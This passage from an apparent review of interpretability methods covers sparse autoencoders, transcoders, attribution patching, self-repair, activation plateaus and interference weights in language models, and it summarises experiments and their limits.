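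where x̂ and ŷ are the SAEs' reconstructions and J_ij is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j. The last term pushes most of these derivatives toward zero, so that each output feature depends on only a few input features. The coefficient λ sets how much reconstruction quality to give up for this.

With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token. But the derivative is zero unless both features are active, so with k = 32 active features on each side, only 1,024 entries need computing. This way, training a pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

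To test whether the derivatives predict larger changes, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from an active input feature and recomputed the output feature. This was a substantial step, since the median activation of the input features was 2.5. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the size of the change nearly matched the size of the derivative in 97.7 percent of 10 million feature pairs. They also plotted 10,000 curves of an output feature against a single input feature. Of these, 88 percent were straight lines, 10 percent were flat up to a threshold and then jumped to a straight line, and 2 percent had some other shape.

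This can be true alongside the failures in the toy models, for several reasons:

- Both features in each pair were active at the start, which is also where the 2024 team found linearization most accurate. The test leaves out features that the step might have switched on.
- A step of 1 is 40 percent of the median activation, and a full ablation would usually be longer.
- The training penalty favors dictionaries with simple connections. Straight lines were noticeably less common with ordinary SAEs.
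- Pythia's MLPs are ungated, so no product of two readings bends the curve.
- The test covers one MLP, starting after normalization and ending before any later layer.

An output feature also adds up contributions from thousands of neurons, so a few neurons crossing their thresholds may barely bend its curve.

Every pair counts equally toward the 97.7 percent, and the penalty makes most derivatives small. Many pairs may therefore agree only because both the derivative and the change are close to zero. The comparison also used absolute values, so it didn't test whether the signs matched.

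In about 2 percent of pairs, the derivative was near zero, but subtracting 1 from the input feature changed the output feature by a large amount. Typically the output feature was just above its threshold, and the subtraction switched it off. With 1,024 active pairs per token, an error rate of 2.3 percent means about 24 wrong predictions per token. A researcher who looked only for large derivatives would miss many of these connections.

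In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse derivatives make it possible to cut connections without changing the model's output. They used a four-layer model with only 216,000 parameters. They ranked the connections between the features of two SAEs, kept only the strongest, and measured how far the model's predictions moved as they varied the number kept. Their score is the area under the resulting curve.

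Jacobian SAEs did 8.5 percent better than ordinary SAEs in total. They were 24.5 and 9.6 percent better in the two middle layers but 14.1 percent worse in the last layer. They were several times worse in the first layer, but the scores there were so small that this hardly affected the total. Penalizing local derivatives therefore gave only a modest advantage when connections were removed completely. The score also depends on how well the SAEs reconstruct activations, so it doesn't isolate the accuracy of the Jacobian.

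The method is also difficult to extend because LayerNorm makes every output entry depend on every input entry, so the efficient formula for the k-by-k block no longer works. Fillingham and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their model to use an elementwise function in place of LayerNorm.

### Attribution patching

Researchers also use gradients to estimate effects on the model's final output. In activation patching, they run the model on two similar prompts, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how much a score changes. This change is the finite effect of a step δ, where δ is the difference between the two activations. Activation patching requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching replaces these runs with the gradient estimate described earlier, using a single backward pass for all components.

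In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the two methods in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The error depended heavily on what they patched. In Pythia-410M, the median relative error was about 4 percent for attention heads and for neurons patched after their activation function. It was 35 percent for neurons patched before the activation function and 45 percent for the whole residual vector. Baroni and colleagues had chosen the residual stream for their experiments without LayerNorm because attribution patching was known to do badly there.

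Gradient estimates were much more accurate for single SAE features. In GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang patched about 2,500 features in each of two layers, on prompts where the model has to name the right one of two people. The correlation between estimated and actual effects was above 0.999 in both layers. This is strong evidence that gradients can work for the directions that interpretability researchers often study, even when many layers follow. However, the test covers one task in one small model, and a few features with large effects can dominate such a correlation.

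Step size probably explains much of the contrast. Since the error grows roughly with the square of the step, a feature that makes up a tenth of the full change would have about a tenth of the relative error, if the curvature is the same. But the separate effects of many features may not add up to the effect of changing them together.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the response of later layers, not to the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. In their tests, that local curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature of the final score. But the local correction they tested, ½σ″(h)δ², omits the gradient of the score with respect to the neuron's output. By the chain rule, this gradient multiplies σ″(h), and it differs greatly between neurons. The gap between 35 percent before the activation function and 4 percent after it also suggests that the neuron's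 own nonlinearity matters a lot.

Attribution patching can fail almost completely in other models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions* (2026) used both methods on π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found no statistically significant correlation between their results (0.089). For one type of input change, the gradient predicted the largest positive effect of any type, but the measured effect was negative.

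### Choosing features by their gradients

Gradients can also influence which features an SAE learns. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) first added random vectors to activations in GPT-2 and recorded how the loss changed. Steps of the same size could differ in effect by a factor of up to a thousand, depending on their direction. The gradient generally predicted the effect better than step length did, especially for small steps and in later layers.

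They then changed how an SAE picks its k active features. An ordinary SAE of this kind picks the features with the largest activations z_i. A gradient SAE picks those with the largest values of

z_i + β z_i |d_i · ∇L|

where L is the model's loss and β is a constant. The product z_i (d_i · ∇L) is the local estimate of what ablating feature i would do to the loss, apart from its sign. With β = 100,000 in their main experiments, this estimate has a large influence on the choice.

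To get a weight reading of each feature, Olmo and colleagues multiplied its direction by the unembedding and noted the top tokens. They then tested the feature by adding its direction to activations in arbitrary contexts. On average, the gradient SAE's features raised the probability of their top tokens more than five times as much as an ordinary SAE's. The strongest features in the two SAEs were about equally strong, but the gradient SAE had fewer features with no effect on their top tokens. So in these contexts, quite a few of the ordinary SAE's features did not promote the tokens predicted by the weight reading.

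The method needs a backward pass through the rest of the model for each batch. Selecting features also requires knowing the token that actually comes next, because the loss depends on it. Since the method uses the slope at the current activation, it can still miss a feature whose slope is small but whose complete removal would matter.

### What the corrections cost

Averaging gradients over several inputs is the simplest correction and takes one backward pass per input. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) sum the rows of an image network's Jacobian to find which parts of a picture affect its output. Averaging the result over slightly altered copies of the picture gave a much clearer image. In the 2024 experiments, averaging over the dictionary feature's 100 strongest examples moved the expected token from 159th to 87th place among about 48,000, but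 the top tokens were still unrelated. Averaging reduces the dependence on any one input, but it can cancel real effects with opposite signs, as in gated neurons, and it doesn't account for how the slope changes during a long step.

Integrated gradients address the last problem by averaging the gradient at several points along the step. In the two-neuron example with a step of 3, ten evenly spaced points give an estimate of 2.7, close to the true 2.5. With enough points the estimate becomes exact, at least for functions without jumps. The method needs one forward and one backward pass per point for each component. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang calculated that ten points would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and about 25 GPU-days for one task.

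A cheaper approach is to add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion:

F(x + δ) − F(x) ≈ ∇F · δ + ½ δᵀH δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang obtain Hδ from a second backward pass, without ever computing H itself, which takes about three times as long as plain attribution patching. They also split the step into five parts and apply the correction to each. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

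| Model and task | Gradient only | Second-order term | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |

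Adding a second-order term to the gradient estimate can change which components seem important. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by its gradient, which understated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order term raised it to 12th.

In Pythia-410M, the steps were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. The correction can also be too small when a neuron starts below its threshold. In the two-neuron example, the second derivative of an inactive ReLU neuron is zero, so the second-order estimate for a step of 3 is still 1.5. A GELU neuron at −5 has almost no curvature either. A second-order term helps when the slope is already changing at the starting point, but it doesn't account for a neuron that switches on later.

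The high remaining errors on factual prompts are harder to explain. Both methods that follow the path should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but their errors level off at almost the same value. In Pythia-410M, integrated gradients did no better with 35 points than with ten. Something other than step size may therefore cause the remaining error.

The second-order term can also help identify unreliable first-order estimates. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate and flag components where the ratio is above 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40 percent of all components, and most of those had smaller errors.

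Another option is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors of many components on one prompt share the same sign. They measured 256 neurons per layer, combining a representative sample with the neurons that had the largest estimates, and shifted the remaining estimates by the representative sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with spending the same computing time only on the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample had to be representative, since shifting by the median error of the largest estimates was worse than no shift in eight of nine settings.

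Zhang and colleagues also found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task, so averaging over prompts does not remove it. For factual prompts in two Qwen models, they estimated each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts and subtracted it from the averages for new ones. This reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79 percent without any measurements on the new prompts. Where such a correction helps, they project that it saves as much computation as it initially required after 500 to 2,700 prompts. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the correction increased the error by 52 percent, probably because the earlier measurements came disproportionately from prompts on which a head's estimated effect was large.

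## Following the effect through all later layers

Residual connections carry a direction forward through the network, so a layer near the end can still use what an early layer added. The Jacobian of a single layer misses these later effects, and it is also inaccurate for large steps. To learn how a direction affects the output, a researcher has to follow it along every path to the output, or change it and measure the result.

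### Paths through the residual stream

Count each attention layer and each MLP as one block. Let x_k be the residual stream before block k, with the vectors of all token positions stacked into one, and let B_k(x_k) be what the block adds:

x_{k+1} = x_k + B_k(x_k)

If J_k is the Jacobian of B_k at the current input, a small step d before the block becomes (I + J_k) d after it, where the identity matrix I represents the residual connection. After L blocks, the step has become

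(I + J_L) … (I + J_2)(I + J_1) d

Multiplying this out gives 2^L terms, one for each path, where a path is a choice of I or J_k at each block. With two blocks, the four terms are d, J_1 d, J_2 d and J_2 J_1 d.

Suppose that the stream is a single number and that the two blocks have slopes of −0.6 and 0.5.

| Path | Effect per unit of d |
| --- | --- |
| Direct, past both blocks | 1 |
| Through block 1 only | −0.6 |
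| Through block 2 only | 0.5 |
| Through block 1, then block 2 | −0.3 |
| Total | 0.6 |

The total is also (1 − 0.6)(1 + 0.5) = 0.6. A researcher who looked only at the next block would find an effect of −0.6, which has the wrong sign.

Reading the next layer's weights covers only one factor of J_1. If the next block doesn't respond to d, so that J_1 d = 0, half of the paths disappear, but the other half remain and d reaches block 2 unchanged. Responses that seem negligible in any single block can also compound over many blocks. If each of 30 blocks has a slope of −0.05, the total effect is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. If each has a slope of 0.05, the total is about 4.3.

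A model with 32 attention layers and 32 MLPs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ paths. One backward pass computes the total local effect on a logit without listing them.

In many models, part of each layer's output cancels some of what the previous layer wrote. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the contributions of whole transformer layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equal in length, this means the second layer cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart mostly wrote in perpendicular or similar directions. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and the Phi models, so experiments on GPT-2 may understate how much adjacent layers cancel each other in other models.

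A large ‖W_in d‖ can therefore mean that the next layer responds to d by cancelling it. In the example with two blocks, changing the first slope from 0 to −0.6 makes block 1 respond more strongly but lowers the total effect from 1.5 to 0.6. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer cancels some directions almost completely and reinforces a smaller set. How often cancellation happens also depends on the token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline averaged 12.4 pairs of adjacent layers with a cosine below −0.1, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability".

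### Splitting a link into a weight and an activation

Transcoders make it easier to follow individual paths, because the direct link between two of their features runs along the residual stream without passing through an activation function. In the formula of Dunefsky and colleagues, leaving normalization aside, feature i adds

f_i(x) (d_i · e_j)

to the pre-activation of a later feature j, where d_i is the decoder vector of feature i and e_j is the encoder vector of feature j. If the dot product is 0.4, feature i adds 1.2 on a token where its activation is 3, and nothing on a token where it is inactive. The dot product gives the strength of the link for all inputs, and the activation determines how much the link contributes on this one.

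A link can also pass through an attention head. The fixed part is then (W_O W_V d_i) · e_j, and the earlier feature's activation is multiplied by the head's attention weight on that feature's token. To trace a longer path, Dunefsky and colleagues start with a later feature, keep the earlier features that contribute most to it on the current input, and do the same for each of those.

Transcoder features don't seem to be harder to understand than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each type from Pythia-410M without knowing which type each one was, and they could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. But the fixed weight between features i and j describes only their direct link. Feature i may also affect feature j by activating a feature in a layer between them. The transcoder also only approximates the MLP, and the formula leaves out whatever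 the transcoder fails to reproduce.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows all of these links for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it from cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They first tested a replacement model, in which these features replace all the MLPs. With the largest dictionary for an 18-layer model, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original model's on half of the test prompts.

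That isn't accurate enough for studying a particular prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP output as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors. Each feature's pre-activation is then exactly the sum of its incoming links plus constant terms. Each link is the source feature's activation multiplied by a weight for that prompt. The weight adds up all the linear paths between the two features, through residual connections and the OV circuits of attention heads, so a single link can represent many paths in the expansion.

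Studying a single prompt also avoids most interference weights, because only about a hundred features are active on each token. A graph can still have millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential features, which typically makes the graph about ten times smaller and reduces the share of the behavior it explains by 20 percent.

In one example, the model has to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features for the word's first letter to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, an effect the graph omits because it holds attention patterns fixed.

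The graph also leaves out changes to the normalization divisors and can't explain the constants, which have no incoming links. On the original prompt, the adjusted model's output exactly matches the real model's, but the constants guarantee this even if the features describe the computation poorly. To test the graph, a researcher has to change something and check whether the real model responds as the graph predicts.

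### Testing one path or the whole effect

The most direct test is ablation. Ablating an SAE feature removes only that feature's contribution, while whole-direction ablation subtracts (d · x) d, the residual stream's entire component along d, including what other features contribute to it. Both tests keep the text and all earlier computation fixed and let every later layer respond, so they measure the total effect of the change. Each test takes one run per direction and prompt.

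*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the total effect from the direct effect, which passes straight to the output. Researchers measure the direct effect by holding the outputs of all later blocks at their original values. In the example with two blocks, removing one unit of d changes the output by −0.6 in total, but by −1 through the direct path.

Path patching measures the effect along one chosen route, such as from a feature through a particular attention head:

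1. Run the model on the original text and store the output of every component.
2. Remove the feature, hold everything between it and the head at the stored values, and record the head's new output.
3. Restore the feature, insert the head's new output, and let the later layers respond.

This isolates the chosen route, but the number of runs grows quickly. With 100 active features and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, testing every feature-head pair takes about 100,000 runs per prompt. A researcher can compute the corresponding weights once for all prompts, using only matrix products.

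The effects of separate paths also don't always add up to the total effect. Like two features, two paths from the same direction may activate a ReLU neuron only together.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed activation. Researchers commonly use zero, an average, or the value from another prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these choices on one scale. For a pair of prompts that differ in one respect, the activation on the original prompt has a dose of +1, the activation on the other prompt has a dose of −1, and the midpoint has a dose of 0. If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, setting it to 3 gives a dose of −1, but setting it to zero gives a dose of −4, which is far below its value on either prompt.

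### When later layers compensate

A model may use a direction even when removing it has a small total effect, because later layers often offset the removal. McGrath and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts and replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts. On most prompts and in most layers, this weakened the model's top prediction less than losing the layer's direct effect alone would have. They had expected it to do at least as much damage, since it could also disrupt later layers. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the top prediction, and some later MLPs opposed that prediction less strongly.

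Researchers call this self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 but the logit drops by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They ablated individual heads in several model families and found self-repair in many later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the logit rose after ablation.

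Part of the compensation comes from normalization. If the final divisor changes from S to S′, the correct token's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a decrease of about 2 percent in the divisor offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30 percent of self-repair.

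Other components also contribute to self-repair. In GPT-2 Small, three "name mover" heads help the model name the right one of two people. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when these three are ablated, two heads that normally work against the answer account for 39 percent of the self-repair. Other heads contribute little in a normal run but start supporting the answer after the ablation.

Self-repair can occur without any backup component switching on when something is removed. In the example with two blocks, removing d lowers the output by 0.6 instead of 1 because the blocks were already cancelling 0.4 of its direct effect. By the definition above, self-repair is 0.4, even though the network is completely linear.

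Ahmad and colleagues tested this explanation in four models, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the difference in logits between the right and wrong answers. They varied the dose λ of these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later directions supported the right answer. Within the normal range of activations, they describe this contribution as

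E(λ) = own + γλ

where own and γ are constants for each direction, except that own can differ between true and false statements. For 68 of the 81 directions, γ was reliably different from zero. It was negative for 52 of them, so their support for the answer rose as the core signal fell. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ±0.5 fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

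The formula also explains why some components seem to switch on even though their response is linear. If own = 1 and γ = −1, the contribution rises in a straight line from 0 in the normal run to 1 at a dose of 0. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten later heads that could be tested on the name task followed such a line, all with negative γ, so this does not explain the other three. In the true-or-false task, normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda's estimate was much higher, but the two studies changed different components in different ways.

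Weights predicted the strength of these links fairly well. For each later direction, Ahmad and colleagues computed the cosine between its input weights and the core neurons' output vectors, relative to random units in the same layer. This score had a rank correlation of between 0.55 and 0.82 with the size of γ in the four models. But it doesn't predict whether a direction supports or opposes the core signal. The evidence also comes mainly from one task and from directions chosen because their output tokens relate to truth or falsity.

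### Large steps through many layers

Compensation is one reason a change early in the network may have little effect on the output. Another is that small changes to a real activation can leave the output nearly the same, while larger ones change it abruptly. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (July 2024), Heimersheim and Mendel rotated residual vectors from an early layer of GPT-2 Small in random directions, keeping their length fixed. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Randomly drawn vectors had no such plateau around them.

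*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) varied the activation after the first layer along a straight line from one prompt's value to another's. For unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed close to the first prompt's, then jumped to the second's. The jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. Hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign along a line with only one jump, so pushing many neurons across their thresholds doesn't necessarily change the output much.

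In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter and the jumps sharper with each additional layer between the change and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost the same curves. The MLPs' Jacobians were much larger near the jump than on either side. A Jacobian measured on the plateau would therefore greatly underestimate the effect of a step that crosses the jump, and one measured at the jump would overestimate the effect of a long step.

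This need not conflict with Zhang and Wang's accurate gradient estimates for single SAE features, because a single feature is usually a much smaller step. Adding a perpendicular feature a tenth as long as the residual vector rotates that vector by about 6 degrees, far less than 40. Plateaus matter more when researchers replace a whole activation or steer a model by adding a large vector to change its behavior.

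Removing a feature can also have a different effect from strengthening it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Jack Lindsey that ablating an SAE feature affected performance much more than doubling its activation. If the effect were linear, ablating and doubling would change performance by the same amount in opposite directions.

Two papers from 2026 examine whether the plateaus depend on direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took pairs of directions for concepts such as wealth and gender. They measured how far they had to rotate an activation before the output changed substantially, both for each direction alone and for mixtures of the two. They summarize the result with an exponent p. If only the overall size of the change matters, after adjusting for how sensitive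 the model is to each direction, p is 2. A larger p means that a mixture requires more rotation than either direction alone.

In Gemma-2-9B, the average exponent p was 2.42 for the concept directions, 2.28 for SAE features and about 2.03 for random directions. Concept directions also had exponents above 2 in five other models. The difference is consistent but modest. Under Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's formula, when p = 2.42, an equal mixture of two equally effective directions has to be about 6 percent longer than either one to have the same effect. The result fits theories in which a network suppresses noise while preserving its features. However, they note that directions with a high exponent don't always behave like features in other ways.

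Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that real activations lie in separate regions and that layers stretch the space between them. When they inserted artificial activations into Llama 3.1 8B, later layers gradually made these behave more like real ones. On this account, steering works when it moves an activation into a different region, so the same vector may do little on one input and a lot on another. In steering toward Chinese, adjusting the vector's length for each input to reach the Chinese region produced 19 percent fewer non-Chinese tokens than a fixed length did.

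### How one feature's effects differ between contexts

Even at its natural size, a feature can affect different outputs in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure this. They studied three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each, trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they used up to 64 contexts where it was active. In each context, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model twice, once with the feature and once without it. The difference in logits between the two runs is a vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary.

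They then compared the directions of these vectors. If removing a feature always has the same effect, differing only in size, the cosine between any two vectors is 1. They called a feature a "directed ray" if its vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. Otherwise, they checked for patterns such as two opposite directions, several clusters or a space with few dimensions.

They expected features that carry factual information to be the most likely to have stable effects, so they selected features that help the model link cities to countries. The table includes only features with usable effects in at least eight contexts.

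| Result | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features analyzed | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Directed ray | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Few dimensions or a weaker one-dimensional pattern | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Opposite directions or several clusters | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Diffuse or unresolved | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No category supported | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 features were directed rays. Low-dimensional effects were much more common, at 14 to 36 percent depending on the SAE, but they usually involved several output directions.

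Hoang and colleagues also selected features that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Across four tasks and three SAEs, they made 239 selections, with some features selected for more than one task. Of these, 159 fit no category, 74 were diffuse, three were directed rays, and three had effects with few dimensions. A feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to promote different tokens, so its effect can't have a fixed direction. Removing nine of the selected features together still lowered accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 percent, whereas removing similarly active features left it at 93.6 percent on average.

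These results are a serious problem for inferring a feature's effect from its direction alone. Each SAE feature has one decoder vector, so its products with the model's weights are the same in every context, but its effect on the logits rarely points in one direction. The exact counts depend on the thresholds for each category, and many features fit no category. All the results come from one layer of one fairly small model.

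### Training features on the final output

End-to-end SAEs take later layers into account during training. An ordinary SAE learns to reproduce an activation as closely as possible, including any details that don't affect the output. For an end-to-end SAE, researchers insert the reconstruction into the model, run the remaining layers, and train the SAE to keep the next-token probabilities close to the original ones. A penalty still keeps most features inactive. A common variant also trains the SAE to keep the activations of later layers close to their original values, because the model could otherwise produce the same output from different intermediate activations.

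End-to-end SAEs needed fewer than half as many active features per input as ordinary SAEs to explain the same amount of the model's performance. They take more compute to train, because every training step requires a forward and backward pass through the later layers.

However, the training objective applies to all active features together, so it doesn't guarantee that each feature has a larger effect on its own. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim changed activations along individual feature directions and found that directions from end-to-end SAEs did not affect the output more than those from ordinary SAEs. Directions from SAEs with fewer active features per input did have larger effects.

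## Whether large weights between features have large effects

An interference weight can be large although the features it connects never affect each other on real text. Such weights occur even on paths without an activation function, gate or normalization.

### How shared dimensions create unwanted weights

A space with m dimensions has room for at most m perpendicular directions, so if a network has more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, and each pair has a dot product of −0.5. Suppose the network reads each feature by taking the dot product with its direction and applying a ReLU. If only one feature is active, with a value of 1, the dot products for the other two are −0.5, which the ReLU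 turns into 0, so all three readings are correct. If two features have a value of 1, each reads as 0.5. If all three do, their directions cancel and every reading is 0, as if none were active.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small ReLU networks learn overlapping directions for features that are rarely active, because the overlap then rarely causes errors. No arrangement can avoid overlap when there are more features than dimensions. For d unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared dot products of all ordered pairs of distinct vectors add up to at least d(d − m)/m. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the sum is at least 400 over 9,900 pairs, so the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.2.

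The weights between features then overlap as well, as Olah explains in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Suppose a layer should connect input feature A to output feature B with a weight of 1 and make no other connections. It can do this by taking the dot product of its input with A's direction and writing that amount along B's direction. But an input feature C that has a cosine of 0.2 with A then also has a weight of 0.2 to B. An output feature D that has a cosine of 0.3 with B has a weight of 0.3 from A and 0.06 from C. A real weight matrix stores many connections at once, so the unwanted contributions add up. Among millions of feature pairs, some of these sums can be as large as the intended weights.

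*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that if two features tend to occur together, overlap between their directions can improve the reading of both. A weight that results from overlap can therefore be useful, so its effect has to be measured.

### A toy model with known connections

In most networks, nobody knows which connections training was supposed to produce. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, therefore used networks with a known answer. Their simplest one compresses a list of feature values x and tries to restore it:

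h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The virtual weights are the entries of U = WᵀW. The network only has to copy each feature to itself, so only the diagonal entries are useful. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, there are 100 useful weights and 9,900 interference weights. Olah and colleagues trained two such networks from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, but a large interference weight in one network did not predict the value of the same weight in the other.

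In this model, size alone largely separates useful weights from interference. A harder case is a network trained to compute y = ReLU(A x + v), where A is a fixed matrix and v is a small negative constant. The network had 128 features in only 16 dimensions. The nonzero entries of A, about 200 of 16,384, are the real connections. The learned virtual weights for real connections and for interference overlapped strongly in size, so no threshold on size could separate them.

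Another experiment shows that large interference weights are likely between features that are never active together. Olah and colleagues divided 200 features into two groups and never activated features from both groups on the same input. The weights between the groups varied more than the weights within each group and included very large negative values. This is probably because the weights between the groups did not increase the training loss.

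Interference can be defined in two ways. The first definition is the difference between a weight's observed value and the value it would ideally have if the network had enough room. If the ideal value is 0.5 and the observed value is 0.8, 0.3 of the weight is interference. The second definition is based on how the loss changes when a weight is removed. If the loss doesn't rise, the whole weight is interference.

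Both require too much compute for large models. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which makes about 10¹⁵ ordered pairs to test.

### Four cheaper measures

Olah and colleagues compared four measures that are easier to compute. In the table, V is the virtual weight from a source feature to a target feature, s and t are their activations, and E is the average over all tokens.

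| Measure | Formula | Weights that score highly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight size | \|V\| | Large weights |
| Expected attribution | V · E[s if t > 0, otherwise 0] | Weights that often contribute a lot to an active target |
| Target-weighted attribution | V · E[s t] / E[t] | Weights that contribute when the target is strongly active |
| Frequency | Share of tokens with s > 0 and t > 0 | Weights between features that are often active together |

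For example, suppose a source feature is active on 1 percent of tokens, always with an activation of 3. Its weight to target P is 2, but P is never active on those tokens. Its weight to target Q is 0.5, and Q has an activation of 2 on those tokens and on another 1 percent. The weight to P is four times as large, but P's expected attribution is 0, while Q's is 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015. For the target-weighted version, Q's E[s t] is 0.06 and its E[t] is 0.04, so Q scores 0.5 × 0.06 / 0.04 = 0.75 and P again scores 0.

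Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The measures that take little compute looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total loss effect they recovered than by how many real weights they found. The researchers call these results preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, reproduced the harder toy model, except that they kept the compressing matrix fixed during training. Removing one weight at a time ignores interactions between weights, so they kept only the highest-scoring weights under each measure, removed all the others together, and recorded the loss. Two methods did far better than all four low-compute measures. One averages gradients at random points between a weight's removed and original values, and the other learns an ordering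 of the weights by gradient descent. Keeping only the top weights in the learned ordering gave a lower loss than keeping every weight, so the interference weights were making the network worse.

In a real language model, Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the features with the largest virtual weights to it had no clear relation to games. Sorting by target-weighted attribution filtered out many of these unrelated features and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. However, some of the highest scores belonged to extremely small weights between features that are often active together. The measure also handles inhibition badly, because if a negative weight keeps the target switched off, then t = 0 and the weight's score is zero.

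They also tried restricting the analysis to one narrow task, addition. They gave an 18-layer model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least 10 of these prompts. Most of the virtual weights among these 2,931 features made sense, for example as links from the digits of the inputs to the digits of the sum. Restricting the features to one task makes it much more likely that the source and target of a weight are relevant at the same time.

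Target-weighted attribution also helps somewhat in predicting what a feature does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that respond to the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. When they asked a model for the color of grass, suppressing one of the features changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. Target-weighted attribution linked the feature with no effect mainly to later features for hexadecimal color codes. Suppressing that feature did change the answer when they asked for the hex value of green.

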